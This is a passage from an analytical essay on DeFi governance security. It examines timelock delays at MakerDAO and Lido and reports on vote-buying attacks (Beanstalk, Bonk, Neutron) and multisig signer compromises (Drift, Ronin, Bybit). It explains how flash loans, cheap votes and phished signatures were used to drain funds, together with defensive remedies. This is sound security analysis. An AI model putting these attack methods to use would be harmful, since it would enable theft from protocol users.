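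The same method could set the length of a timelock, but the time would be spent differently. Software can quickly recompute a rollup's results and find an error, so most of the five days is for getting the proof onto Ethereum. Someone reviewing a permission change has to read it, realise that it is harmful and then persuade people to cancel it. MakerDAO's *Governance Pause Delay*, a page of its operating manual, says the main consideration in setting the delay is the time needed to gather enough votes for a cancellation.

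A delay counted in blocks can also shrink without anyone deciding to change it. Arbitrum's challenge period ran for 6 days and 8 hours, below the old minimum, because it was configured for an Ethereum block every 13 seconds. Blocks have taken 12 seconds since Ethereum changed its method of validation in 2022. Similarly, the ENS voting period of 45,818 blocks is a week at 13.2 seconds a block but only about 6.4 days at 12. Stating the delay in hours avoids this problem.

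### MakerDAO's changing delay

MakerDAO, which renamed itself Sky in 2024, issues DAI, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Borrowers create DAI by depositing other assets as security. Holders of the governance token, MKR, vote on the rules by locking their tokens in support of a contract that contains the proposed changes. The contract with the most tokens locked in its support takes control after a delay and can then move the deposits.

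| Date | Delay | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0 | Launch of a new version |
| February 2020 | 0 to 24 hours | Researchers simulated an attack on the vote |
| March 2020 | 24 to 4 hours, put to a vote | Crash in cryptocurrency prices |
| October 2020 | 12 to 72 hours | Threat from flash loans |
| March 2023 | 48 to 16 hours | Fears about another dollar token, USDC |
| April 2023 | 16 to 48 hours, put to a vote | Return to the previous setting |
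| March 2024 | 48 to 16 hours | Unscheduled vote that also raised interest rates |
| April 2024 | 16 to 30 hours | Partial return |
| February 2025 | 30 to 18 hours | Fear of an attack on the vote |
| April 2025 | 18 to 48 hours | Part of a wider set of changes |
| April 2026 | 24 to 48 hours, proposed | Weekly vote on rule changes |

The delay also moved between these dates. It was 12 hours by October 2020, 48 by March 2023 and 24 by July 2025.

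MakerDAO's code included a delay at launch, but the engineers left it at zero because they thought a bug in the new system was much more likely than an attack on the vote, as Mariano Conti, the head of smart contracts, explained in The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020). With a 24-hour delay, they would have had to wait at least 24 hours after discovering a bug before a fix could take effect. Conti expected the balance of risks to shift as the system ran without trouble.

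In December 2019 the developer Micah Zoltu published a description of how somebody with about $20 million of MKR could take $340 million of deposits at once. MakerDAO acknowledged that the publicity made an attack more likely and proposed a 24-hour delay. The vote narrowly failed. Conti blamed the holidays and added that some voters had come to agree with the original reason for setting the delay to zero.

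In *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020) then tested the attack on a copy of Ethereum's state as it stood on 7 February 2020. Voters had locked about 150,000 MKR, of which the winning contract held about 76,000. But whenever voters moved their support to a new contract, the tokens were split almost evenly between the old and new contracts for a while, so an attacker with 50,000 MKR, worth $27.5 million, could win the vote. The attacker could then take about $470 million in ether deposits and create unlimited DAI.

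An attacker could have quietly gathered the tokens in less than two months at 1,000 MKR a day, about a ninth of the normal trading volume. Spreading them over 100 accounts would have made them harder to spot, and all 100 could have voted within two blocks, leaving other voters one block to react. In late 2019 an unidentified holder added about 66,000 MKR to the winning contract, possibly to make an attack harder. Gudgeon and colleagues point out that this holder had more than enough tokens to carry out the attack.

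Gudgeon and colleagues also designed a version that needed almost no money. The attacker would take out a flash loan, obtain MKR with it, win the vote, seize the deposits and repay the loan, all in one transaction with a fee of about $15. The lending pools happened to be too small for this at the time. Any delay would have blocked this version, because the attacker would have received the deposits too late to repay the loan. On 7 February, Gudgeon and colleagues told MakerDAO about the attack, and on 18 February they told it about the flash loans. MakerDAO announced a 24-hour delay on 21 February.

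The simulation is good evidence that a delay of zero was unsafe, since the sums came from the live system. It is much weaker evidence for choosing 24 hours over 12 or 72, because that choice depends on how fast MKR holders could have organised a defence, which nobody had tested.

The first cut to the delay came within a month, after cryptocurrency prices crashed on 12 March 2020. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed shortening it from 24 hours to 4, along with changes to interest rates and lending limits. MakerDAO's manual gives extreme market movements as a reason for a shorter delay, because even the most urgent change must normally wait for it to end.

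Flash loans became a concern again in October 2020, after one project had used one to help win a vote. The delay stopped a borrower from seizing the deposits within a single transaction, but borrowed tokens could still win the vote and start the delay. The other holders then had to gather enough MKR to cancel the change before the delay ended. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) on flash loans, put forward on 30 October, proposed raising the delay from 12 hours to 72 to give them more time. It also removed two emergency switches that an attacker with borrowed votes could have misused.

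The two aims conflicted in March 2023. On 7 March, MakerDAO was considering a proposal to raise the delay from 48 hours to 72 to give holders more time to respond to an attack. Four days later USDC, a dollar-pegged token that backed part of DAI, fell below a dollar. MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) instead proposed temporarily cutting the delay to 16 hours.

That cut to the delay also had to wait, because MakerDAO, like OpenZeppelin's timelock, applies the old delay to any change in the delay. Unchained (2023) reported that the emergency measures voters approved on 11 March would take effect 48 hours later. One measure lowered the daily limit on DAI created with USDC from 950 million to 250 million. MakerDAO soon proposed letting voters skip the delay when they cut a lending limit to zero, as its *Emergency PSM Changes* (2023) describes.

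Restoring the longer delay took more time than shortening it. MakerDAO's *Increase the GSM Delay to 48 Hours* (2023) opened a three-day poll on 27 March, and the binding vote, MakerDAO's *Raising GSM Pause Delay, Recognized Delegate Compensation, DAI and MKR Streams* (2023), followed on 5 April. By then the temporary setting had lasted more than three weeks.

The next cut lasted longer. In March 2024, MakerDAO (2024) held an unscheduled vote to reduce the delay from 48 hours and raise the interest rate on DAI savings from 5% to 15%. A month later, MakerDAO's *Increase GSM Pause Delay, Increase Spark MetaMorpho Vault Maximum Debt Ceiling* (2024) proposed raising the delay from 16 hours to 30. The delay did not return to 48 hours until spring 2025. A temporary reduction with no end date lasts until somebody organises another vote, so an organisation that shortens a delay in an emergency would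 do well to make the change expire automatically.

**A shorter delay as a defence.** In February 2025 Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) proposed cutting the delay from 30 hours to 18 to protect the protocol from possible attacks on the vote. In earlier years, the same danger had been the reason for a longer delay. Sky did not explain how a shorter delay would help. It lets defenders put countermeasures in place sooner, but an attacker's changes also take effect sooner. The proposal also let people borrow more against their MKR.

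Those involved disagreed about the motive. In Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate*, a participant called PaperImperium described the affair as a typical policy dispute and said that Rune Christensen, Sky's founder, had moved his borrowing to the protocol, where he could vote with his collateral. Blockworks left open whether the vote had protected Sky or concentrated control over it. The case shows that the majority an adjustable delay is meant to restrain can also vote to shorten it. The wait before each reduction gives opponents some warning, but here it was only 30 hours.

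In April 2025, Sky's *STAR2 Allocation System Updates, Increase GSM Pause Delay* (2025) proposed raising the delay between approving a change and carrying it out from 18 hours to 48. It also allowed the approved changes to run only between 14:00 and 21:00 UTC on weekdays. A change approved on a Friday evening with a 48-hour delay therefore could not take effect until Monday afternoon, when more people are likely to be at work.

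Objectors' powers changed at the same time. In May 2025, when the delay was 48 hours, Sky (2025) proposed disabling the emergency shutdown, which a minority of MKR holders had been able to trigger, and registering a contract that lets voters cancel a waiting change. The same 48-hour delay therefore protects a minority less than it did before, because a minority that loses the vote can no longer shut the system down and has to persuade others during the wait or leave.

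By 24 July 2025, Sky (2025) gave the delay as 24 hours. Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) opened a poll on 27 April 2026 on raising it back to 48 hours, as part of a package of eight amendments to Sky's rules. Such a poll amends the rulebook, so 48 hours is the last value proposed and is not known to be in force. A later proposal with the same title, dated 24 August (Sky, 2026), mentions the delay and its exceptions but not its length. It would let authorised operators adjust some limits within set bounds without a full vote.

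MakerDAO began with no delay and added one under threat. ZKsync, a rollup, has instead shortened the delay for its advisory votes. ScopeLift's *Adjust GovOpsGovernor Parameters for GAPs* (2025) cut the wait before voting begins from seven days to three, to make decisions more efficient. Advisory votes don't move money by themselves, so a shorter wait there risks less harm.

### Letting objectors lengthen the delay

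MakerDAO's voters had to choose one delay for nearly every change and adjust it when circumstances changed. Lido's delay grows as more people object. Lido accepts deposits of ether, uses them to help validate transactions on Ethereum, and gives depositors a token called stETH in return. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on how the protocol works, so a bad decision could cost depositors their money even though most of them have no vote.

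Lido had already given its voters a partial remedy. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a second phase of its votes, in which voters can only oppose a proposal or withdraw their support. This stops anyone from casting many votes in favour at the last moment, when others have no time to respond, but LDO holders still make the decision.

Dual governance, which Lido introduced in 2025, gives depositors a say. After LDO holders approve a change, it waits for a few days. Depositors who object can lock their stETH in a special contract during that time. If they lock less than 1% of all stETH, nothing happens. At 1% the delay becomes 5 days, and it rises in a straight line to 45 days at 10%. For a locked share of s percent, between 1 and 10, the delay in days is

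5 + 40 × (s − 1)/9

The delay is about 9 days with 2% locked and 25 days with 5.5% locked. If at least 10% is still locked after 45 days, Lido starts what it calls a rage quit. The objectors exchange their stETH for ether, and no approved change can take effect until their withdrawals are complete. The system launched with these parameters.

A fixed timelock delays every change equally, including the many that nobody opposes. Under Lido's rules, an uncontested change waits only a few days, while one that a substantial group of depositors opposes can wait much longer. Depositors object by locking their tokens, which they cannot sell or use in the meantime, and this discourages frivolous objections.

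The longer delay holds up all approved changes, including any that the objectors support. One very large depositor could reach the 1% threshold alone and delay a useful repair, while thousands of small depositors would have to coordinate within days to reach it. If potential objectors miss a harmful change during the initial wait of a few days, the delay isn't extended and the change takes effect when that wait ends.

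## Case reports of attackers who won the vote

Some attackers can pass a harmful change under a protocol's own voting rules, without breaking its software. Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and incidents at DAOs. In 14, someone used governance tokens they had bought, borrowed or already held, and in nine, someone exploited voters' habits or voting websites.

The table covers cases in which voting weight decided the outcome. Its third column lists only the wait after the vote, because a harmful proposal may attract little attention until it has passed.

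| Case | Cost of the votes | Wait after the vote | Who could then stop the change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Fee for a flash loan of about $1 billion | None | Nobody | About $182 million |
| Compound, July 2024 | COMP held by the proposer's side | Two days | The proposer | None of the $24 million at stake |
| Token of Power, June 2026 | A majority of 16,384 tokens | None | Nobody | About $1.58 million |
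| Bonk DAO, 2026 | $4.09 million, which the attacker got back | None | Nobody | About $20 million |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | Minutes at most | Validators, by halting the network | About $1.8 million |
| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | Unreported | Two days, by its 2024 settings | No guardian in 2024 | About $1 million |

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Under its emergency rules, a two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect immediately if it had been posted at least 24 hours earlier. Depositors received voting power as soon as they made a deposit.

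On 17 April 2022, an attacker whose proposal had already waited the required 24 hours took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. According to Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025) in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, the loan brought the attacker's share of the votes to about 80%. The attacker passed the proposal, emptied the protocol and repaid the loan in a single transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

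Beanstalk had a delay, but it ran while the proposal still lacked a majority, and reviewers had almost nothing to inspect. The proposal was described as a donation to Ukraine, but it pointed to an address where the attacker had not yet placed any code.

Putting the same 24-hour delay after the vote would have given depositors a day to withdraw, but it would not by itself have cancelled the borrowed votes. To exclude those votes, Beanstalk needed a snapshot of voting power taken before the loan. After the attack, Beanstalk added a multisig so that people would have to sign before a change took effect.

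### Replaced code at Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. In May 2023 an attacker bought some of its governance token, TORN, and posted a proposal that closely resembled one voters had already accepted. The voters approved it. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the new proposal had one deliberate difference, a function that let the attacker delete its code. After the vote, the attacker deleted the code, put malicious code in the same place and withdrew TORN.

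A longer delay would have given people more time to study the harmless version. A timelock that identifies each change by a hash, as OpenZeppelin's does, would not necessarily have detected the switch either. The hash covers the address that the timelock will call and the instruction it will send, but not the code stored at that address. To detect a switch, voters have to approve a hash of the code itself, and the timelock has to check the code against that hash just before execution.

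Ethereum has since restricted the deletion function, so this exact method no longer works there. An attacker can still get the same result if voters approve a call to a proxy contract whose logic the attacker can change later.

Voters can also be wrong about what they are approving when nobody intends to deceive them. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a popular voting website, turned votes against a proposal into votes in favour. The site showed the transaction in a form that few people could read, so users signed it without noticing the error. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug changed a result.

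### Time to bargain at Compound and Indexed Finance

In July 2024 a large holder known as Humpy and a group of allies won a vote at Compound, by about 52% to 48%, to move about $24 million worth of COMP into a vault that the group controlled. The group described this as an investment that would earn income for COMP holders, and opponents called it an attack. The two sides settled before the transfer took place, and Humpy cancelled the proposal in return for a plan to share part of Compound's income with holders who lock up their COMP.

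Compound's two-day timelock made this settlement possible by leaving time to cancel the transfer. But the losing side could not cancel it while the proposer kept enough votes, and a new proposal to reverse the decision would have taken at least a week.

A guardian with the power to cancel proposals could have changed this. Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, listed Compound among four protocols with such a guardian, but Feichtinger and colleagues found none there in March 2024. The opponents therefore had to bargain. Humpy's group probably had a reason to listen, because a long fight could have lowered the price of the COMP it already owned.

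Indexed Finance, a protocol for managing portfolios, had less money at stake but was even more vulnerable, because most people had lost interest after a hack in 2021. Its timelock contract still held various tokens. On 16 November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying the governance token, proposed to take control of the timelock, voted in favour and then sold the tokens. One of the founders appealed for help, and voters narrowly defeated the proposal. Anyone could have cancelled it without a vote, because the sale had left the attacker below the minimum for making proposals, but nobody did.

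Six days later another attacker tried the same thing with more tokens, and the opponents could not outvote them. But the opponents had already posted a proposal that would permanently lock everyone out of the timelock, leaving the attacker nothing to take. The attacker could not vote it down because its snapshot came before their token purchases, and it was a day ahead in the queue, so it would take effect first. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000.

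Both settlements needed a waiting period, but the defenders of Indexed Finance also had a credible threat, which they had only because they started a day early.

### Four takeovers in 2026

Token of Power, a small project, had no waiting period. AMBCrypto reports that its voting software let one person create a proposal, vote on it and carry it out in a single transaction. In June 2026 an attacker with a majority of the tokens used this to create 10 billion more. According to The Defiant's *Attacker Mints 10 Billion TOP Tokens Through Governance Takeover*, the attacker swapped the new tokens for ether worth about $1.58 million. The ether came from a trading pool, so the losses fell on the people who had funded the pool, some of whom may never have voted.

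Bonk DAO gave its members five days to vote. Hypernative (2026), which sells blockchain monitoring, describes how an attacker acquired 882.3 billion BONK, worth roughly $4.09 million. That was 1.003% of the supply, just above the level needed for approval. Some members noticed and voted against the proposal, but with only about 710 million BONK, so the attacker outvoted them by more than 1,200 to one. When voting closed, the attacker immediately carried out the proposal and took 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury, worth about $20 million at the price the attacker had paid for the votes. The attacker then withdrew the $4.09 million stake.

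The Bonk DAO members who objected saw the danger in time, but they lacked the votes to defeat the proposal and had no other way to stop it. A two-day timelock would have helped only if someone had the power to cancel the proposal during the delay.

Control was much cheaper at Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos family of networks whose developers had moved it to long-term maintenance earlier in 2026. In September, somebody posted a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment in using AI to govern a blockchain. Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, reports that the proposal contained 11 commands to change the administrators of contracts belonging to two applications, Astroport and Drop.

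About 11 minutes before voting closed, the attacker bought 31.62 million of Neutron's tokens for $20,199 and staked them, locking them up to help secure the network in exchange for votes that counted immediately. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) adds that the proposal was on an expedited schedule, which left less time to find it. After winning, the attacker switched ten contracts to a malicious version and began emptying them. Antipov puts the active part of the attack at about 24 minutes, so there cannot have been a useful delay between approval and effect.

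The applications had their own multisigs, but the network's vote could override them, so a signer at Astroport who saw the proposal could not have blocked it. Only the networks' validators could still act. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that a pause at Neutron trapped about $5 million, and that validators of a neighbouring network, Cosmos Hub, stopped that network for over 24 hours to trap another $2.2 million. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, $1.8 million of the $9.5 million in the contracts got away. The rescue depended on luck as well as speed, because most of the money was still on networks whose operators were willing to halt them.

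The evidence about Hifi Finance, a lending protocol, is thinner. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on one blockchain researcher, Spreek. In October 2026, Spreek said that an attacker had won a last-minute vote, created 25 million governance tokens and then moved about $1 million of users' collateral.

Hifi's settings in March 2024, as Feichtinger and colleagues recorded them, look cautious compared with Neutron's. The snapshot came nearly two days after a proposal, voting lasted five days and a two-day timelock followed, but there was no guardian. If those settings still applied in 2026, the attacker must have held the votes before voting began and cast them late. Users would have had two days afterwards to withdraw, but nobody could have cancelled the change. The settings may well have changed, though, because the 2024 survey found no function for creating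 new tokens at Hifi, and the attacker apparently used one.

### Why control was so cheap

A purchase of votes pays for itself when

V > C − R

where V is the value that one successful vote can seize, C is the price of the votes and R is what the attacker recovers by selling or withdrawing them afterwards. At Bonk DAO, V was about $20 million, while C and R were both about $4.09 million, so the votes cost the attacker almost nothing. At Neutron, V was about 470 times C even if the attacker never resold a token.

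Low turnout lets an attacker win with few tokens. Dotan and colleagues found that the average share of circulating tokens used in votes was 3.7% at Aave, 6.4% at Uniswap and 11.2% at Compound, three of the largest protocols. An attacker opposed by all of Aave's usual voters, and no one else, could have won with slightly more than 3.7% of the tokens. Turnout also tended to be lower when Ethereum's transaction fees were high, since each vote costs a fee, so an attacker can wait until fees rise.

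V is hard to measure. Feichtinger and colleagues compared each DAO's treasury with the value of the tokens that owners had delegated for voting. Ampleforth's treasury, excluding its own token, was worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes. Such a gap gives outsiders a reason to buy in, and it may also lead existing holders to form a majority and share out the treasury. But a vote can reach more than the treasury. In the same survey, Hifi's treasury was worth about 0% of its delegated votes, which made it look like a poor target, but the attacker in 2026 took users' collateral.

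Blockaid, a security company that analysed several of the 2026 takeovers, points out that a single vote could create tokens, empty the treasury or replace the software, depending on the project. Blockaid and Hypernative both sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in stressing the danger, but the transactions they describe are public.

Inattention affects every term of the inequality, and an attacker can test for it. The DAO of Synthetify, a protocol on the Solana blockchain, had been inactive since December 2022. In 2023 an attacker bought more tokens than the DAO's three largest holders had combined and posted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then posted a proposal containing malicious code, which passed without opposition and released the DAO's funds. The earlier proposals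 had worked like the harmless requests an organisation uses to test its reviewers, and confirmed that nobody was reviewing.

Feichtinger and colleagues found that small projects in their sample were more exposed to this than large ones. Participation can stay low even for a protocol's final decisions. White notes in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that only two wallets voted on whether to close Abracadabra, the issuer of another dollar-pegged token.

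### Remedies and their limits

**Snapshots and holding periods.** A snapshot taken before voting defeats flash loans. It would also have made the attacker at Neutron buy earlier, where anyone watching could have seen it. It does not stop an attacker who buys votes in advance, as at Indexed Finance, or borrows them for several days against collateral. It also excludes defenders who buy or delegate tokens after they see the threat.

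A stricter version gives more weight to people who lock their tokens for longer. At Curve, an exchange, voters lock tokens for up to four years, and their voting power shrinks as the lock nears its end. Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting. The lock also lowers R, because the attacker must still hold the tokens when the theft affects their price. However, newcomers have little say, and early holders can become entrenched.

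A patient attacker can lock up tokens for a long time to gain votes and still profit at the protocol's expense. Humpy did this at Balancer, another exchange, where he gained 35% of the voting tokens about two years before the vote at Compound. Dotan and colleagues found that he directed about $1.8 million of Balancer's rewards to a trading pool he had set up, while the pool earned Balancer only $17,000.

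**A delay after the vote.** Of these cases, a delay would have helped most at Beanstalk, Token of Power and Neutron, where the attackers needed only minutes. Users could have withdrawn their money, which reduces V, and operators could have stopped the networks before any money moved. At Compound, the delay allowed a negotiation. A delay cannot help with code that changes after approval, and it does little to protect money that nobody can withdraw, such as a shared treasury, unless somebody can cancel the proposal.

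At Aave, six of ten keyholders could veto a proposal when Dotan and colleagues studied it. A similar group at Bonk DAO could have rejected the theft during the five-day vote, however many tokens the attacker held. Such a group needs authority over the vote, which the multisigs at Neutron lacked, and its members need to monitor proposals. They can also block changes they merely dislike. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a weaker form in which a small group can only prolong a vote, giving others time to respond.

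Late votes may justify automatically extending the voting period. Decentraland, a virtual world run by a DAO, has considered doing this whenever activity surges near the end of a vote. Under such a rule, the purchase at Neutron would have extended the vote. An attacker with a large enough majority would still win, but later and in public.

A higher quorum raises C, but it also raises the turnout that legitimate changes need. Bonk DAO would have needed a quorum of about 5% of the token supply for the votes to cost as much as its treasury was worth. That is about the average turnout in the 2024 survey, so such a quorum would block many ordinary proposals. Even then, the attacker could have recovered the money spent on votes.

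No quorum, however high, could have protected Neutron. GoPlus Security, whose estimate Antipov cites, valued all the staked tokens that carried voting power at about $113,000. At that price, an attacker could have spent slightly more to outvote all the existing stakers and gain control of assets worth over 80 times as much.

**Limits on what a vote can do.** When votes are this cheap, a protocol can instead reduce what an attacker gains by winning (V). It can cap the share of the treasury that one proposal may spend, or keep users' deposits out of reach of any vote. An attacker can get around a cap with repeated proposals, so it works only if somebody responds to the first. Removing a power is safer, but then nobody can use it for a repair. After the two attacks, Indexed Finance chose to move control of its timelock from token holders to a multisig run by former contributors.

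## Case reports of attackers who won over or deceived the signers

When Indexed Finance moved control from its token holders to a multisig, it stopped anyone from buying control on an exchange. An attacker can still steal a multisig's keys or trick the keyholders into signing. On 1 April 2026, thieves took more than $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, after two members of its five-person council had unknowingly signed away control.

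### Six months of preparation at Drift

Drift's customers deposited money and traded with borrowed funds. Its multisig council held the administrator's rights, which allowed it to choose which tokens counted as collateral, choose the source of their prices and set withdrawal limits. Two signatures were enough to transfer those rights to someone else.

In its first detailed account, Drift (2026) traced the theft to people who approached its contributors at a conference in autumn 2025 and claimed to run a trading firm. Over the next six months they discussed strategies with the contributors, met them at events in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared software with the contributors. Drift suspects that one copied a code repository that ran hidden commands and another installed a fake wallet app, though it called these findings preliminary.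 In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

Background checks might not have exposed the visitors, who had built false careers and professional networks to pass such checks. Michael Barnhart, who investigates North Korean hacking, said in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) that two of the three front men seemed not to know what they were involved in.

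A signed Solana transaction normally expires after 60 to 90 seconds, so a thief must use a stolen signature almost at once. A durable nonce, which helps people who sign on an offline computer, keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that phishing or misleading requests led two council members to sign such transactions. c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, thinks the requests looked like routine business.

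| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four accounts for durable nonces appear on the public ledger, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council after a change of members, which makes signatures for the old one useless |
| 30 March | Another such account appears, linked to a member of the new council |
| 1 April, about 16:05 UTC | The thieves submit the signed transactions and become the administrator |
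| 1 April, 18:31 UTC | Drift pauses the protocol |

The takeover needed two transactions, about two seconds apart. The thieves then used their administrator powers to make Drift accept their own nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, raise the withdrawal limits and borrow Drift's real assets against the token. BlockSec counts 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, an anonymous but detailed account, puts them within 128 seconds. By either account, Drift's pause came more than two hours too late to stop the withdrawals.

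Drift had commissioned several audits of its code, and c4lvin points out that the code worked as designed. The audits did not cover how people managed the administrator's rights.

BlockSec estimates the loss at $285.3 million, and Drift estimates it at $295.7 million. The estimates differ because Drift's list of stolen assets includes 125,000 SOL, Solana's own currency, whose value matches the gap to within a few dollars.

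Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, delayed two of the thieves' transfers until late July, according to Drift's (2026) recovery plan. At the prices in Drift's list of stolen assets, those transfers were worth about $5.3 million, just under 2% of the loss.

### Conflicting accounts of an earlier delay

BlockSec and c4lvin agree that the new council had a timelock of zero. Other accounts add that Drift had removed an earlier delay. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) describes the removal as part of the reorganisation on 27 March. Choudhury's *Inside the Drift Exploit* (2026) gives the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours". Safeheron's *The $300M Lost Post-Mortem* also reports that Drift changed the delay to zero before the attack.

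TRM Labs and Choudhury cite no record of the old setting, and the word "typically" suggests that Choudhury was describing common practice. All three accounts come from companies that sell security services. In its updates, Drift promises timelocks for the relaunch but doesn't mention having had one before. The removal is therefore plausible but unproven, though it is well established that there was no delay on the day of the theft.

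The old threshold is also in doubt. Rekt reports that the reorganisation lowered it from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5, but BlockSec treats two signatures as already enough on 23 March. Rekt also gives the new council's age as seven days, when it was at most five, so Rekt's details need some caution.

Who or what was at fault depends partly on whether Drift ever had a delay. If it had one and removed it, a single administrative reorganisation removed the protection from every later change. If it never had one, the council had been able to hand over the platform instantly since long before the reorganisation. Some similar services on Solana had delays. Rekt reproduces a comparison that lists 12 hours at Jupiter Lend and Kamino, and one day at Solstice.

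### Seven thefts that met the threshold

| Case | Loss | Signatures needed | How the attacker obtained them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | About $622 million | 5 of 9 | Took over one company's four validators and used an old permission to obtain a fifth signature | None |
| Harmony, June 2022 | About $100 million | 2 of 5 | Stole keys that the company stored | None |
| WazirX, July 2024 | About $230 million | 4 of 6 | Signers saw one transaction on screen and signed another | None |
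| Radiant, October 2024 | About $50 million | 3 of 11 | Malware on three developers' computers hid what they were signing | None |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Nearly $1.5 billion | Several | An altered web page showed the signers a routine transfer | None |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285 million to $296 million | 2 of 5 | Misleading requests for signatures that did not expire | None |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | About $12 million | 100 of 150 | Unpublished, though the theft carried the protocol's valid signature | None reported |

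Ronin and Harmony ran bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, and Chainflip swaps tokens on one blockchain for tokens on another. WazirX and Bybit are exchanges, and Radiant is a lending protocol. Fortune (2022) reports Ronin's loss, and *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports Bybit's.

This table isn't enough to calculate how often a given threshold fails. That would require the number of multisigs of each size and the number of failed attacks, but projects may not notice failed attacks and have little reason to publish them. Drift's 2-of-5 and Chainflip's 100-of-150 each appear once, but this doesn't make them equally risky. Large thefts also get more attention than small ones, and thieves who can spend months on an attack choose targets that hold a lot of money.

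Governments or investigators have attributed every theft in the table except Chainflip's to North Korean groups. Another kind of adversary, such as a dishonest employee, might get past signers quite differently.

### The permission that Ronin forgot to revoke

Ronin is a blockchain for Axie Infinity, a game by the company Sky Mavis. Nine validators controlled withdrawals from Ronin's bridge, and any five could approve one. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so an attacker who broke into the company should have been one signature short.

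Ronin's *Community Alert* explains how the attacker obtained the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran one of the other validators, to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When the attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems the following March, they could use that permission to obtain Axie DAO's signature.

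ForkLog (2022) reported that the break-in began when the attacker phished one Sky Mavis employee. On 23 March 2022 the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC.

L2BEAT counts organisations instead of keys. If the other five validators belonged to five different organisations, the 5-of-9 scheme was really 2-of-6, because Sky Mavis needed only one of them to approve a withdrawal. Once Sky Mavis could also sign for Axie DAO, the real threshold was one organisation, although the rules still required five signatures and no one had voted to lower that number.

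Axie DAO made the grant knowingly and for a sensible reason, so this failure differs from deceiving a signer. The grant was probably harmless for the month or so it was needed. The danger came from leaving it in place for about three more months. A 90-day limit would have prevented the theft by this route, because even a permission that began on 30 November would have ended on 28 February, more than three weeks before the attack.

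A grant with an automatic end date expires even if nobody remembers to revoke it. If the need continues, somebody has to request a renewal, which gives the approvers a reason to review the grant. ENS likewise put a two-year limit on its guardian council's protected power to cancel proposals. A useful permission can lapse at a bad moment, but a warning some days beforehand reduces that risk, and a lapsed permission is usually easier to restore than stolen money.

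A delay alone would probably not have prevented the Ronin theft. The company discovered it on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user could not make a withdrawal. Since the missing money went unnoticed for that long, a suspicious request might well have sat unread in a two-day queue.

### What the signers had in common

In most of these cases, one weakness gave the attacker several signatures. One operator ran four of Ronin's validators, and one company held Harmony's keys. The signers at WazirX relied on a shared display, and so did the signers at Bybit. The three Radiant developers were all using infected machines. The earlier calculations represented common causes like these as a 2% chance of losing every signer at once.

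Drift's two signers belonged to the same project, whose contributors all dealt with the same fake trading firm, though the signers do not seem to have shared a compromised machine. The reorganisation would also have led them to expect unusual requests. BlockSec suggests that signers are more likely to approve an administrative request during such a transition. According to Hypernative, only one member of the old council stayed on, so at least one of the two signatures that worked must have come from a new member, apparently within three days of the handover.

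Chainflip has the highest threshold in the table, and its case is the least explained. It divides its signing key among 150 validators, any 100 of whom can sign together, and replaces the key every three days. Under the earlier assumption that an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each signer, the chance of controlling 100 is less than one in 10^60. Somebody nevertheless produced a valid signature. White reported on 21 November that Chainflip had identified how the key became exposed but had not published its findings. A flaw in software that all the validators run seems the most likely cause, because an attacker who collected shares of the key one at a time would have had only three days to get 100 of them.

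Adding signers without raising the threshold can make theft easier. Radiant required signatures from any three of 11 people. If each signer independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, attackers would succeed 9.0% of the time, compared with 0.86% for a 3-of-5 account. The larger group did, however, protect Radiant better against absences.

A group can look for weaknesses that its signers share by checking how many signatures a thief would gain by taking over each employer, device, program and shared document. If taking over any one of them would yield enough signatures to pass a change, the threshold makes the group feel safer than it is.

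Drift plans to share its signers' identities only with people who need them, which would make it harder for an attacker posing as a business partner to choose whom to befriend. This conflicts with L2BEAT's rule on publishing names or pseudonyms, which outsiders need to judge whether the signers are independent. Publishing only pseudonyms is a partial compromise, but users then have to trust someone else's word that 12 pseudonyms belong to 12 unconnected people.

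### Showing signers what they are approving

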